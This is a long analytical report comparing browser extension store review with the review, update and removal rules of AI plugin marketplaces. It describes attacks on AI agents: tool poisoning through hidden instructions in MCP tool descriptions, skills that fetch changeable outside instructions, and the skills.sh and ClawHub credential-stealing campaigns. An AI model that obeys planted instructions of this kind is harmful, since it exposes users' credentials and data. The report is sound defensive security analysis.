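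Developers get only one appeal, so they need a good explanation of the violation the first time. Sinclair, who works for AppBox, which provides subscription payments for extensions, complains that developers didn't get one. Sinclair's *Thousands of Users Affected* lists seven extensions, with more than 260,000 users in total, that Google removed under its spam policy. Google told the developers in the removal emails that they could fix the problem, but replied to their appeals that it would not reinstate the extensions. According to Sinclair, Google even rejected new versions without the AppBox payment screen.

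One of the seven, My Location Guard, had carried a Featured badge. Its developer posted a separate request for help in May 2026, also asking what to fix (Durgan, 2026, *My Location Guard Extension removed for “spamming activity”*). The two posts partly describe the same case, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence of a wider problem. Google may have had a good reason to treat the extensions as spam. But if it had decided never to reinstate them, telling the developers that they could fix the violation wasted their time.

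Sometimes Google sends a warning but the developer misses it. In *HELP*, AlixBlog Team describes losing an extension with over 100,000 users after the warning got lost among emails about new reviews. The developer accepted the blame but suggested that Google send a follow-up. A reminder a few days before the deadline would take Google almost no effort and wouldn't help attackers.

Users also need better notices. In August 2026, GoFullPage, a screenshot tool with more than 11 million users, disappeared from the Chrome store, and Chrome and Brave disabled it for some users. Brave warned that it might be unsafe, but the developer said the cause was a copyright complaint and that Google was working to restore the extension, according to Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026).

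Users reported the disabling in the same week the extension disappeared, although Google's published procedure allows several weeks between an ordinary takedown and disabling. Google may have taken the page down before people noticed, or it may not always follow that timetable. Many people wondered whether attackers had taken over a tool they had used for years. If a notice had mentioned copyright, they would have known they didn't need to check their accounts for stolen data.

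## How far AI plugins resemble browser extensions

The history of the extension stores gives some reason to expect trouble in marketplaces for AI plugins. The argument has four premises:

1. A listing-time check judges one package at one moment.
2. Much of the serious harm in extension stores came from what that check missed or could not see.
3. AI plugins share the features responsible: cheap publication, wide access and change after approval.
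4. Nothing about AI plugins makes them enough easier to vet to offset this.

Therefore, a marketplace that relies mainly on listing-time checks will host harmful plugins for long periods.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true, for instance if attackers found AI plugins unprofitable. The conclusion is only that some harmful plugins will stay listed for a long time, which could be true even if nearly all plugins are harmless. It doesn't apply to a marketplace that puts serious effort into checking updates and plugins it has already published.

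### One package at one moment

The first premise is hard to dispute. A reviewer can also consider who submitted the package, since a developer's record is some evidence of what they will do next, although Cyberhaven's good record didn't protect its users.

For some AI plugins, the reviewer doesn't get a package. The entry for a remote MCP server may contain little more than a name, a description and an address. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry in August 2026. None listed the server's tools, because the registry has no field for tools.

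### Harm that review missed

When a store reviews every extension it lists, any harm from a listed extension is harm that review failed to prevent. The second premise is therefore almost certainly true, and the interesting questions are how much harm occurred and what kind.

Google's WebEval study found 50 million users infected by malicious browser extensions. Nobody knows the total number of harmful extensions, because researchers can count only those that someone caught, so nobody can say what share of them store review stops. A store that removes many extensions may have more malware than its rivals, or it may just search more thoroughly.

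For the analogy, it matters whether harmful code was in an extension when it was listed or was added later. A better reviewer could have found the waiting mechanism in the StegoAd extensions, which was in the package from the start, but no reviewer could have found the malicious code in Save Image as Type at listing, because the extension's buyers added it years later. The published cases are too few and too unevenly reported to show which kind did more damage. If most of the damage came from code present at listing, a marketplace with better reviewers could do much better than Google did.

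### Publication and access

Skills are very easy to publish. A skill needs only one file, a text file of instructions, and Li and colleagues report that ClawHub, a marketplace for skills used by the OpenClaw agent, accepted submissions from any account more than a week old.

A skill can also have wider access than an extension. Chrome enforces the manifest, so Home Currency can't read cookies unless its manifest requests that permission. A skill's author can list the tools it needs in a field called `allowed-tools`, but the skill standard doesn't require the list to be enforced. Claude Code uses the field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. A reviewer might therefore approve a skill because of a limit that isn't enforced where the user runs it. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato showed how much an approval can allow, using a skill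 presented as a GIF maker that also downloaded and ran ransomware.

Some AI plugins have much less access. A model file that contains only numbers can do less than Home Currency. OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins, offered from 2023, ran on their developers' own servers, and the model could request only the operations listed in a manifest. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. It closed the system in April 2024, and Li and colleagues say that few developers or users had adopted it. Plugin systems therefore don't have to grant wide access, though people apparently wanted it.

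### Change after approval

According to Li and colleagues, a user's approval of a skill applies to the skill's name, so it carries over to any later version of the files. When a Chrome extension requests a new permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission, but the skill standard has no equivalent rule.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, in July 2026, an attacker changed the files behind listings on skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel, while the listings stayed the same. The attacker first copied the genuine skills of a popular AI tool called Paperclip into a look-alike repository. The copies were on skills.sh by July 5, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them then. On July 11 the attacker added an installation guide that told agents to download and run a program that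 stole login credentials.

Vercel removed the skills on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then they had been malicious for 22 days, and skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs. That figure combines several related skills, so the number of victims is unknown. The skills had been clean for only about six days before they turned malicious, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* calls the trick "patience". Most of the installs probably came after the change, and a second check within a week of it could have protected most of those users.

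A remote MCP server can change even more quietly, because its operator can replace the program without publishing anything. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. About 41% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but a program already connected to the server gets no notice of a move, and an attacker who took over a server's entry could make the same change.

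Operators had at least entered those changes in the registry. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unannounced changes by sending test requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers and repeating them eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently, although the researchers had fixed the version of every server. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, perhaps because other packages that the servers depended on had changed. A different answer isn't evidence of an attack, and this kind of test would miss a tool that answers as before but also copies the user's data.

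Honest developers change their tools so often that a harmful change is hard to notice. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the tools in servers' earliest versions had changed by the latest versions, and another 22.1% had been removed. If an agent warned its user about every change, the user would probably soon stop reading the warnings.

### Instructions that steer an agent

Reviewing extensions doesn't prepare a reviewer for plugins made of written instructions. Home Currency's code does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Suppose its developer instead writes a skill with the sentence "Check the user's recent receipts to find out which currency they prefer." What the agent does then depends on the model, the user's request and the files it can reach. It might open one receipt or search the whole disk. The sentence could come from an honest developer or from one who wants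 the receipts for another purpose. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer can tell which only by knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and a skill's short description is usually too vague to show that.

MCP servers have a similar weakness in the descriptions of their tools. When an agent connects to a server, the server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software adds this list to the text the model reads, and the model uses it to decide which tool to call. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that the descriptions are free text and that the protocol doesn't validate them.

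An attacker can hide instructions for the model in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. For example, the description of a tool for adding numbers might tell the model to read a file of passwords first and include its contents in the request. The server needs no suspicious code, because it only receives what the model sends. A misleading description in the Chrome store can fool a person, but the browser doesn't treat it as instructions.

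The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, so a poisoned description can also affect how it uses the other tools. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with showing that a malicious description could change how an agent used a trusted tool from a different server. Invariant Labs had drawn attention to tool poisoning in April 2025.

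Tool poisoning nevertheless seems to be rare. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for openly worded hidden instructions and found none. When a search of *n* items finds nothing, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true share is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 14,353 servers, the limit is about 0.027%. But the scanner could search only the tool descriptions it had extracted, which came from 4,238 repositories. Using that number as *n* raises the limit to about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The scan would also have missed disguised instructions and any description that a remote server sends but that isn't in its published code.

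### Skills that are harmful together

Two skills that are harmless separately can cause harm when an agent uses both. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup skill that copies the user's keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. Another developer's debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic files. If a malicious web page gets the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, the credentials become public. Neither developer intended harm, and a reviewer who saw only one skill could reasonably approve it.

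Gandhi and colleagues found two real cases among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, one involving a skill that retrieved past conversations and the other a skill that sent messages on Slack. They confirmed both with test attacks and had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Two cases suggest that the problem is uncommon so far, at least in the forms their scanner recognizes.

Checking for harmful combinations of skills at listing time is difficult because there are so many combinations. A marketplace with *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills from ClawHub, which form nearly 2.3 billion pairs, and harmful combinations can also involve three or more skills. Software could rule out most pairs quickly, but the marketplace still wouldn't know which skills a particular person uses together. Someone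 with 20 installed skills has only 190 pairs, so it makes more sense to check combinations on the user's computer when they add a skill. Gandhi and colleagues designed their scanner to do this.

### What a reviewer can inspect

A check at listing time can establish more about some kinds of plugin than others. The two skill rows in the table draw on Li and colleagues' analysis.

| Plugin | What a reviewer can inspect | What can change afterwards | What a marketplace can switch off |
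|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only skill | All of the instructions, but not everything an agent might do because of them | The text in later versions, and any outside page the agent is told to read | The listing, but usually not installed copies |
| Skill with scripts | The instructions and the scripts' source code | The same, plus any packages the scripts download without fixing a version | The listing, but usually not installed copies |
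| Remote MCP server | Tool descriptions and answers to test requests; source code only if the operator shares it | The program, the tool descriptions and the answers | The listing, and also connections if the marketplace's owner runs the assistant |
| Model file | The file format, any program code inside, and the model's output in tests | Nothing in a downloaded copy, though the publisher can upload a different file | The listing and further downloads, but not downloaded copies |

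A text-only skill seems easiest to review, but only if it contains all of its own instructions. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which the company Air Security published a skill with harmless files that told agents to consult a documentation page its researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review in a community repository and spread, the researchers put new instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had found nothing wrong with the skill. The AI Email Writer extension had the same weakness.

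Many skills work this way. In a survey by the same company, 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or about 12%, relied on outside instructions that could change. Most of their authors presumably just wanted to link to current documentation.

A downloaded model file doesn't change, so a check of it remains valid for as long as the user keeps that copy. In this respect, model files suit listing-time review better than extensions do. But a reviewer can't read the numbers in a model file the way one reads a script. Reviewers usually test the model's output instead, and these tests can miss a backdoor that has no effect until a particular input triggers it.

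A marketplace has little control over skills once people have installed them, because the skill format has no mechanism for marking installed copies as withdrawn. After the skills.sh campaign, users had to remove their copies by hand. The ability to forcibly disable installed copies, as Chrome can with extensions, would have been very useful.

### Are AI plugins easier to vet?

Some AI plugins are probably easier to review than browser extensions, because most skills are short and written in plain language. Only about 10% of the ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues studied came with code files, so a reviewer can often read a whole skill in minutes, much faster than an extension's minified code. The attacker on skills.sh put the harmful instructions in a secondary file, which agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main file would miss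 them, but reading the other files is not much work.

Review has also become much cheaper. Mozilla stopped having people review every version because it had too few reviewers, whereas ClawHub has an AI model assess nearly every skill. A marketplace can repeat this check whenever the files change, which is probably the biggest advantage AI plugin marketplaces have over the extension stores of ten years ago.

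Automated review still makes mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner caught about 96% of the bad skills in one benchmark, close to WebEval's rate. ClawHub's scanners often disagree about which skills are suspicious. An AI reviewer also has to read text written by the attacker, who may try to mislead it.

Kraishan could get source code for two thirds of the servers in the MCP registry, so outsiders can look for problems without waiting for the marketplace. This helps a great deal with programs that run on the user's computer. It helps less with remote servers, because a reviewer can't confirm that the operator is running the published code. Mozilla's method of rebuilding an extension from its source wouldn't work for them.

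Outside researchers can identify harmful code quickly when it is in the package itself. The attacker behind the skills.sh campaign also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to Zenity Labs, other researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second in under one. The skills stayed up for three weeks. They were harder to recognize because they contained only an instruction to download the malicious program, but more people were also watching PyPI. Researchers could find malicious skills sooner as more of them scan the skill marketplaces.

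The most important difference between AI plugins and browser extensions appears after installation. A browser runs an extension's code without evaluating whether each step makes sense. A model that reads a skill's instructions may refuse to follow them, and the host (the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools) can stop an action or ask the user about it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) argues that the host is well placed to do this because it can observe both the model's intended action and the tool it selects. If Home Currency were a skill and the agent tried to send a bank page to an unknown server, the host could ask the user first, which could prevent harm that no check at listing time would have predicted.

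Model refusals and user approvals offer less protection in practice. The model normally doesn't see a script's code, so it can't refuse what the script does in the background. Gandhi and colleagues point out that if a user has chosen "always allow" for a command, the agent can run it without asking again. Users who see many requests may also approve them out of habit. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that existing defenses concentrate on the tools and leave gaps at the host.

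The conclusion would still hold if hosts stopped most harmful actions, because a blocked plugin can stay in the marketplace. But it would be less worrying, because attackers would have less reason to publish harmful plugins and slow removal would do less damage.

The fourth premise is therefore strongest for remote servers and for skills that depend on outside pages, because readable text and cheap reviewers don't help with changes made after review. It is weak for a short skill that contains all its instructions and stays at a fixed version.

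### The earlier case of Alexa skills

AI plugin marketplaces are too new for anyone to know how long harmful items will stay listed. The skill format is little more than a year old, and the oldest entry in the official MCP registry dates from September 2025. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has a longer history.

Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. It called their additions "skills", though they worked more like remote MCP servers than like today's agent skills. When someone spoke to Alexa, Amazon converted the speech into a structured request and sent it to the developer's server, which returned the words for Alexa to say. Amazon checked each skill before listing it, and again if the developer changed its settings or the phrases it responded to, but not if the developer changed the program on the server.

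In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues examined 90,194 skills they had collected from seven national stores in January 2020. They also tested Amazon's review by submitting skills of their own, including a trip planner, which Amazon approved. They were then able to change the program on their server, without Amazon's approval, so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary.

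Amazon's check of developers was no more reliable. Lentzsch and colleagues published skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, but Amazon stopped them from using Philips. They attributed the difference to individual employees who checked the names by hand.

They found much less evidence of actual abuse. In the US store, 9,948 skills shared their spoken name with at least one other. Alexa could open a skill automatically when a user said its name, so an attacker could have tried to divert another developer's users by copying a name. Yet they found no substantial malicious use of similar names. Some developers had published near-copies of their own skills to make Alexa more likely to choose one of them.

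Weaknesses in a marketplace do not always lead to widespread harm. Alexa skills were easy to publish and to change after approval, but a typical skill had little access. It could get a phone number only if somebody said it aloud. An agent skill that runs on a developer's computer may be able to read passwords and keys directly, which makes it far more attractive to thieves. In that respect, agent skills are closer to browser extensions than to Alexa skills.

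Amazon later tested skills after listing them as well as before. Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, published harmless test skills and then made them ask for personal information without good reason. They found that Amazon kept testing new skills for some weeks and removed several of theirs. It missed others because the tests were periodic and didn't cover every conversation. The researchers also examined 637 public skills that asked for personal information and judged 141 suspicious, because neither their permissions nor their stated purpose explained the request. The developers of some may have been careless rather than malicious. Because Amazon was already re-testing skills, the study can't show how long the test skills would have stayed listed if Amazon had relied on the first check alone.

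## The review, update and removal rules of AI plugin marketplaces

AI plugin marketplaces follow three main designs, which differ mostly in who checks the plugins. The operator of a curated directory examines each plugin before listing it. An open catalogue lets almost anyone publish and relies on software to spot bad plugins. A registry records who published a plugin and where to find it, and leaves others to check the program itself.

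OpenAI runs a curated directory for ChatGPT and Codex. A plugin appears there only after OpenAI has approved it and the developer has chosen to publish it, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. ClawHub is an open catalogue that accepts submissions from week-old accounts and has an AI model assess nearly every skill. The official MCP registry follows the third design.

Anthropic has two directories. One lists connectors, its name for the MCP servers that people connect to Claude. The other lists plugins, packages that can hold skills, hooks and server connections. The plugin directory is curated, while the connector directory is closer to an open catalogue. By default, Anthropic lists a new connector after an automatic scan, and its reviewers test only some connectors more closely.

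The operators give different reasons for their choices. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* justify minimum standards on grounds of trust, since users expect plugins to be safe and to respect their privacy. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, works directly with plugin authors it trusts and reviews every submission. It plans to admit more authors as its vetting improves, so it seems to regard strict curation as a starting point.

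The Model Context Protocol project wants to keep its registry open and has little capacity to moderate it. It tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leaves closer checks to other catalogues that reuse its entries, such as GitHub's. This is a reasonable choice for a community project, but it protects only users whose catalogue runs those checks.

### ChatGPT plugins and what replaced them

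OpenAI opened its first curated marketplace, for ChatGPT plugins, in 2023 and closed it in April 2024. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) studied the marketplace while it was running and described how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. OpenAI had reviewed every plugin, but the paper still found some that showed how such attacks could happen. These examples don't mean that the plugins' developers intended harm.

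OpenAI first replaced plugins with GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. In 2025 it introduced apps, and on December 17 it opened submissions to all developers (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It later combined apps and skills under the old name "plugins". According to the software company Alpic, OpenAI moved existing apps into the new section without asking developers to resubmit them.

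Unlike the old plugins, the new ones can also include skills, whose instructions the agent follows itself.

### The rules compared

The table covers the four catalogues with the most detailed public rules. "Not stated" means the operator's rules for developers and users don't answer the question.

| | OpenAI directory | Anthropic connectors | Anthropic plugins | Model Context Protocol registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
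| Proof of identity | Verified person or business, and control of the server's domain | Paid Claude plan; no proof of domain ownership | Eligible Claude account with write access to the GitHub repository | Control of a GitHub account or a domain |
| Checks before listing | Automated scans and a review team | Automated scan; people test each tool only for the Verified label | Validation and security scan; a reviewer reads versions the scan holds back | The publisher's name and the format of the entry |
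| New versions and changed tools | New review for skills and listing text; automated checks for tool definitions | No new submission for changed tools; "ongoing" reviews on no stated schedule | Same scans for every new version | New entry for a new version; no check of the code |
| Reports | From users; no deadline stated | Through a vulnerability disclosure program; no deadline stated | No deadline stated | Through GitHub; no deadline stated |
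| Effect of removal on existing users | Plugin becomes unavailable; effect on local copies not stated | Not stated | Updates stop, and installed copies may disappear | None stated; other catalogues decide whether to drop the entry |
| Reasons | To the developer; publication not stated | Reviewer's feedback to the developer; publication not stated | To the developer; publication not stated | Not stated |
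| Appeal | Yes | Escalation by email | Once per decision | Yes, through GitHub |

### Who may publish

OpenAI checks identity most strictly. A developer must verify their own identity or that of a business, and OpenAI rejects plugins submitted under any other name. If the plugin has a server, the developer must also place a token from OpenAI at a fixed location on the server's domain to show that they control it.

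Publishers don't have to give a legal identity to the MCP registry, but they have to prove that they control the name they use, through GitHub or their own domain. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a company's domain name and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, makes spam harder.

Anthropic requires no such proof of domain ownership for its connector directory, as it notes in a comparison with the registry. Developers must promise that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, and reviewers expect a server's domain to match the service. But a developer can make that promise falsely, so the registry has a firmer test of domain ownership than Anthropic's directory, although the registry does the least checking overall.

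For plugins, Anthropic checks with GitHub whether the developer's account can change the repository. This stops people from submitting someone else's project directly, but it wouldn't stop them from submitting a copy. The attacker on skills.sh would have passed this check because the attacker owned the look-alike Paperclip repository.

Someone could also impersonate a whole marketplace, because Claude Code users can add catalogues from outside Anthropic, and one of these could have an official-sounding name. According to its *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Anthropic reserves names such as `claude-plugins-official` and blocks obvious imitations. Claude Code checks the reserved names every time it loads a marketplace, so a name that Anthropic reserves later also stops working for anyone already using it.

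These tests make it harder to pose as another publisher, and verified identities should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. But the tests don't show what a publisher intends, and they would have done little to prevent an attack like the one on Cyberhaven, where the attackers acted through a real company's account.

### Checks before listing

Suppose Home Currency's developer turns the extension into a ChatGPT plugin. The plugin has a remote MCP server with one tool, `convert_price`, and a skill with instructions for when the agent should use that tool.

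According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer uploads the package as a ZIP file and connects the server. Software then checks the listing text, scans the skill, and collects each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. The skill scan can take up to two hours, and the developer can't submit the plugin until the skill passes.

The developer must also give the reviewers eight test cases, a video and a login for a test account with sample data. Five of the test cases cover requests that the plugin should carry out, such as converting a price in yen. The other three cover requests that it should not carry out, such as having Home Currency pay for the item.

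These tests are good at showing whether a plugin works but worse at showing whether its developer is honest, because the developer chooses the test cases and supplies the account reviewers use. A dishonest developer could program the server to recognize that account and return only harmless responses to it, a trick similar to the one StegoAd's servers used. Reviewers can try other requests, but they still see only what the server sends back.

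OpenAI also doesn't promise that a person will look closely at every plugin. It says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", although the test cases are clearly meant for people.

Some of OpenAI's rules make the review easier by limiting what developers can submit. Each operation must be a separate tool with its own description. A developer can't offer one general tool that looks up further operations and runs them, because reviewers would never see those operations listed. Google bans interpreters in Chrome extensions for the same reason. OpenAI also excludes packages with hooks from its public directory, so a developer who needs hooks has to distribute the package for manual installation in Codex.

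Anthropic has a similar rule for connectors. It rejects a tool that can both read and change data through a catch-all request, even if the description explains which requests are safe. Developers must provide at least one tool for reading data and another for changing it.

Anthropic also bans instructions that tell Claude to fetch further instructions from an outside source. This would rule out a skill like Air Security's, which relied on an outside page. The rule is one of the more useful in any of these directories because it keeps the instructions where a reviewer can read them. A reviewer can easily find a link to outside documentation, but it is hard to decide whether the link breaks the rule, because a tool's documentation often consists of instructions on how to use it.

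#### Community and Verified connectors

A new connector normally appears in Anthropic's directory with the label Community. Anthropic may then look more closely at connectors that its systems flag as highly useful. Reviewers test each tool, and a connector that meets the requirements receives the Verified label. Developers can't apply for the Verified label.

Reviewing useful connectors first makes sense because, as in the extension stores, a mistake about a popular item affects far more people. Anthropic directs its slower reviews to connectors that more people are likely to use.

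It also means that a connector can gain users before anyone has examined it in depth. Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat, including Community ones, but it reminds the user about the limited review before connecting to a Community connector. Anthropic also allows embedded websites only in Verified connectors, which makes it harder for a Community connector to display a fake assistant page, as AI Email Writer did.

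According to Anthropic, the Verified label means that the tools worked and the connector met the policy when Anthropic reviewed it, and it "isn't a security audit". Many users will probably take the label's checkmark as a broader assurance, as with Microsoft's Featured badge.

#### Plugins and registry entries

Anthropic examines plugins more closely than Community connectors. It validates the files and runs a security scan, and some findings require a reviewer to read the version before it can appear. By default, a reviewer also publishes every version that passes, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of the code that reviewer reads.

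The MCP registry leaves malware scanning to the services that host the packages, such as npm and PyPI, and to the catalogues that reuse its entries. This can work for a server that people download as a package. But a remote server may have no public package for those services to scan, so only a catalogue can check it, by connecting to the server and testing it.

### Changed tools and new versions

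OpenAI's rules for updates depend on what has changed. If Home Currency's developer edits the skill or the listing text, the plugin needs a new package version and another review. If the developer changes the tools on the server, OpenAI detects the change with a scan, which it runs daily or when the developer asks.

The scan compares the tools with the definitions OpenAI has already approved. Suppose the developer makes three changes on Monday:

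- `convert_price` gets a new description.
- A new tool called `price_history` appears.
- An old tool called `list_currencies` disappears.

After the next scan, `list_currencies` disappears from ChatGPT. The new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and users keep the old description of `convert_price` until the new description passes. OpenAI decides on each tool separately, so a problem with one doesn't have to delay the others.

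This is a strong defense against a developer who gets a harmless description approved and then adds hidden instructions, because the new text reaches the model only if it passes the checks. The time between scans delays legitimate updates but doesn't expose users to an unapproved description.

The scan doesn't cover the program behind the description. OpenAI keeps a copy of the approved definition but not of the server, and a change to the server takes effect immediately. Home Currency's developer could change the server to save every price and shop name it receives. The comparison would find nothing, because the description and inputs of `convert_price` would stay the same.

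The server's answers can also change without a scan. The model reads these answers as well as the tool descriptions, so an attacker could take an instruction that would fail the check in a description and send it with the converted price instead. OpenAI's rules forbid this kind of behavior, but OpenAI can enforce them only if someone notices the violation.

OpenAI apparently used to be stricter about changes to tool definitions. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small change to a tool's description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and was told that every such change needed a new version and another review. The current system is much faster for developers and focuses human review on the package and appeals. Whether it is less safe depends on how good the automated checks are.

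A developer can't quietly move an OpenAI plugin to a different host either. One of OpenAI's guides requires a new plugin for this, while another tells the developer to contact support. But the MCP registry lets developers change hosts and keep the same identifiers.

#### Changes to Anthropic's connectors

Anthropic lets developers change a connector's tools without submitting anything. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would use the new tools from the next connection. Anthropic has since removed that statement but still lets developers deploy changes directly to the server. It says it reviews listed software on an ongoing basis, but its terms state that it has no obligation to monitor that software. Users can't tell how often Anthropic reviews a connector again.

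The rules for the listing page are stricter than the rules for the tools. If Home Currency's developer renames `convert_price`, an Anthropic reviewer has to approve the new name on the page, even though the renamed tool is already running.

Changes to a tool's labels can matter more than changes to its name. The developer marks each tool as read-only or, if it changes or deletes data, as destructive. Claude always asks the user before using a destructive tool, but it can use a read-only one without asking each time. If a developer labels a tool that deletes files as read-only, Claude may use it without ever asking the user. Anthropic's scan before listing might catch a false label, but the developer can change the labels after listing. OpenAI includes these labels in its repeated scans.

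#### Changes to plugins and registry entries

Anthropic treats plugin files differently from connectors. The developer names a branch or tag in a GitHub repository, and Anthropic scans each new version it finds there. Users keep getting the last published version until a new one passes and goes live. If a new version fails the security scan, later versions also have to wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

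With this arrangement, the attacker on skills.sh could not have changed the files behind an approved listing without triggering another scan. That scan might have missed the harmful installation guide, but it would have run on the day the guide appeared.

Anthropic can let later versions of a plugin go live automatically after they pass the scans, so an attacker who takes over such a plugin can publish a new version without a human reviewer if it gets past the scans. A plugin can also refer to a remote server, which can change at any time even though the plugin's files stay fixed between versions. If the server is the developer's own, they have to submit it separately as a connector.

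Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces. For community and third-party marketplaces, Anthropic leaves automatic updates off by default, so users receive neither harmful updates nor security fixes until they install them themselves. Chrome's update default for ordinary users does not vary by an extension's source.

Publishers can't edit a version's details in the MCP registry once that version is public. They have to add a new version instead, which makes changes to the entry easy to trace. But the registry doesn't examine the new version's code, and a remote server can still change without a new version.

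### Reports and removal

Anyone who finds a malicious server in the MCP registry can open a public issue on GitHub with a title that begins "Abuse report:". The Model Context Protocol project also asks them to report the package to the service that hosts it. OpenAI reviews reports from its users, and Anthropic directs people to its vulnerability disclosure program. None of the three gives a deadline for acting on a report.

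OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to remove an item at any time and for any reason, which lets them act quickly when they suspect an attack. The registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Its rules explicitly allow servers with security vulnerabilities to stay listed, and the Chrome store has often kept vulnerable extensions in practice.

OpenAI is much less clear than Google about what happens to existing users when a plugin is removed. Google publishes its procedure for disabling installed copies of Chrome extensions. A ChatGPT plugin with no published version becomes unavailable, and a developer who deletes a plugin removes it from ChatGPT and Codex. That should stop new calls to a remote server, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to skill files already on someone's computer.

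Anthropic doesn't say whether removing a connector from the directory ends existing connections. It could probably block many of them, because calls from Claude to connectors pass through Anthropic's systems, where it measures errors and delays. But a connection doesn't depend on the listing. When a provider changes the address in its listing, people who connected earlier stay on the old address, and Claude then labels their connector "custom". Users can also add a server by its address even if the directory doesn't list it.

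A user who learns about a problem can disconnect the connector, and Anthropic then deletes the login tokens it holds for that connector. Disconnecting doesn't recover anything the server has already copied.

Anthropic says that when a developer asks for a plugin to be removed, people who have installed it stop receiving updates and their copy "may be removed". Marketplaces for Claude Code can also record that a plugin no longer exists, so that existing installations can adjust automatically. But "may" doesn't guarantee that a harmful plugin will be removed from a user's computer, and Anthropic doesn't say whether installed copies are treated the same way when it removes a plugin for malware.

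When the registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as "deleted" and normally leave its details available. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises other catalogues to keep this status up to date, and suggests that they may prefer to drop the server. A catalogue that updates its copy once a week could offer a known malicious server for several more days. The registry can't switch off servers that people have already set up, so those users would have to hear about the removal some other way.

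### Reasons and appeals

OpenAI tells developers which checks their plugin failed, and Anthropic lists the rules that a plugin version breaks. If a plugin fails Anthropic's security scan, the developer may also see the type of problem, such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". Google gives developers no such detail after judging their software to be malware.

A hint like that is very useful to an honest developer, especially if the data goes to a service they forgot to mention. An attacker can also use it by changing the code until the warning disappears. Anthropic limits an organization to ten submissions in 24 hours, but the limit doesn't apply to new versions of a plugin the organization has already submitted. Anthropic also makes later versions wait for a reviewer after a failed security scan, which is more useful here because it stops an attacker from trying one change after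 another on a published plugin.

None of the operators promises to tell the public why it removed something. Anyone can read the registry's discussions on GitHub, but an entry marked "deleted" could have been malware, spam or a server that stopped working. Researchers who study removals will have the same difficulty as with the Edge and Firefox stores.

Developers can appeal a decision by replying to OpenAI's email announcing it, or through the dashboard if the dispute is about a changed tool. Automatic tool updates stop while OpenAI considers a dashboard appeal. If Home Currency's developer needs to fix a tool urgently, accepting the finding and changing the tool will usually be quicker than appealing, even if the finding is wrong.

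Anthropic allows one appeal for each decision about a plugin. An appeal no longer applies if the developer publishes a new commit, and a developer can't appeal a rejection after editing or resubmitting the plugin. So a developer who appeals has to leave the plugin unchanged until Anthropic answers, and Anthropic doesn't say how long that takes.

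## What audits of AI plugin marketplaces have found

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub, the open catalogue for the OpenClaw agent. Within a week they had uploaded hundreds. Much of what researchers know about harmful skills comes from this campaign or from the audits that followed it.

### The ClawHub campaign

The first known malicious skill, a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket, appeared on January 27. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills by January 29 and 386 between January 31 and February 2. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of them, including 28 near-identical copies of a skill that claimed to keep software up to date.

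A typical skill was advertised as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarizing YouTube videos, and came with several hundred lines of plausible documentation. A section called "Prerequisites" listed another program that users had to install first. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus software could not scan. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, and it downloaded malware that steals saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

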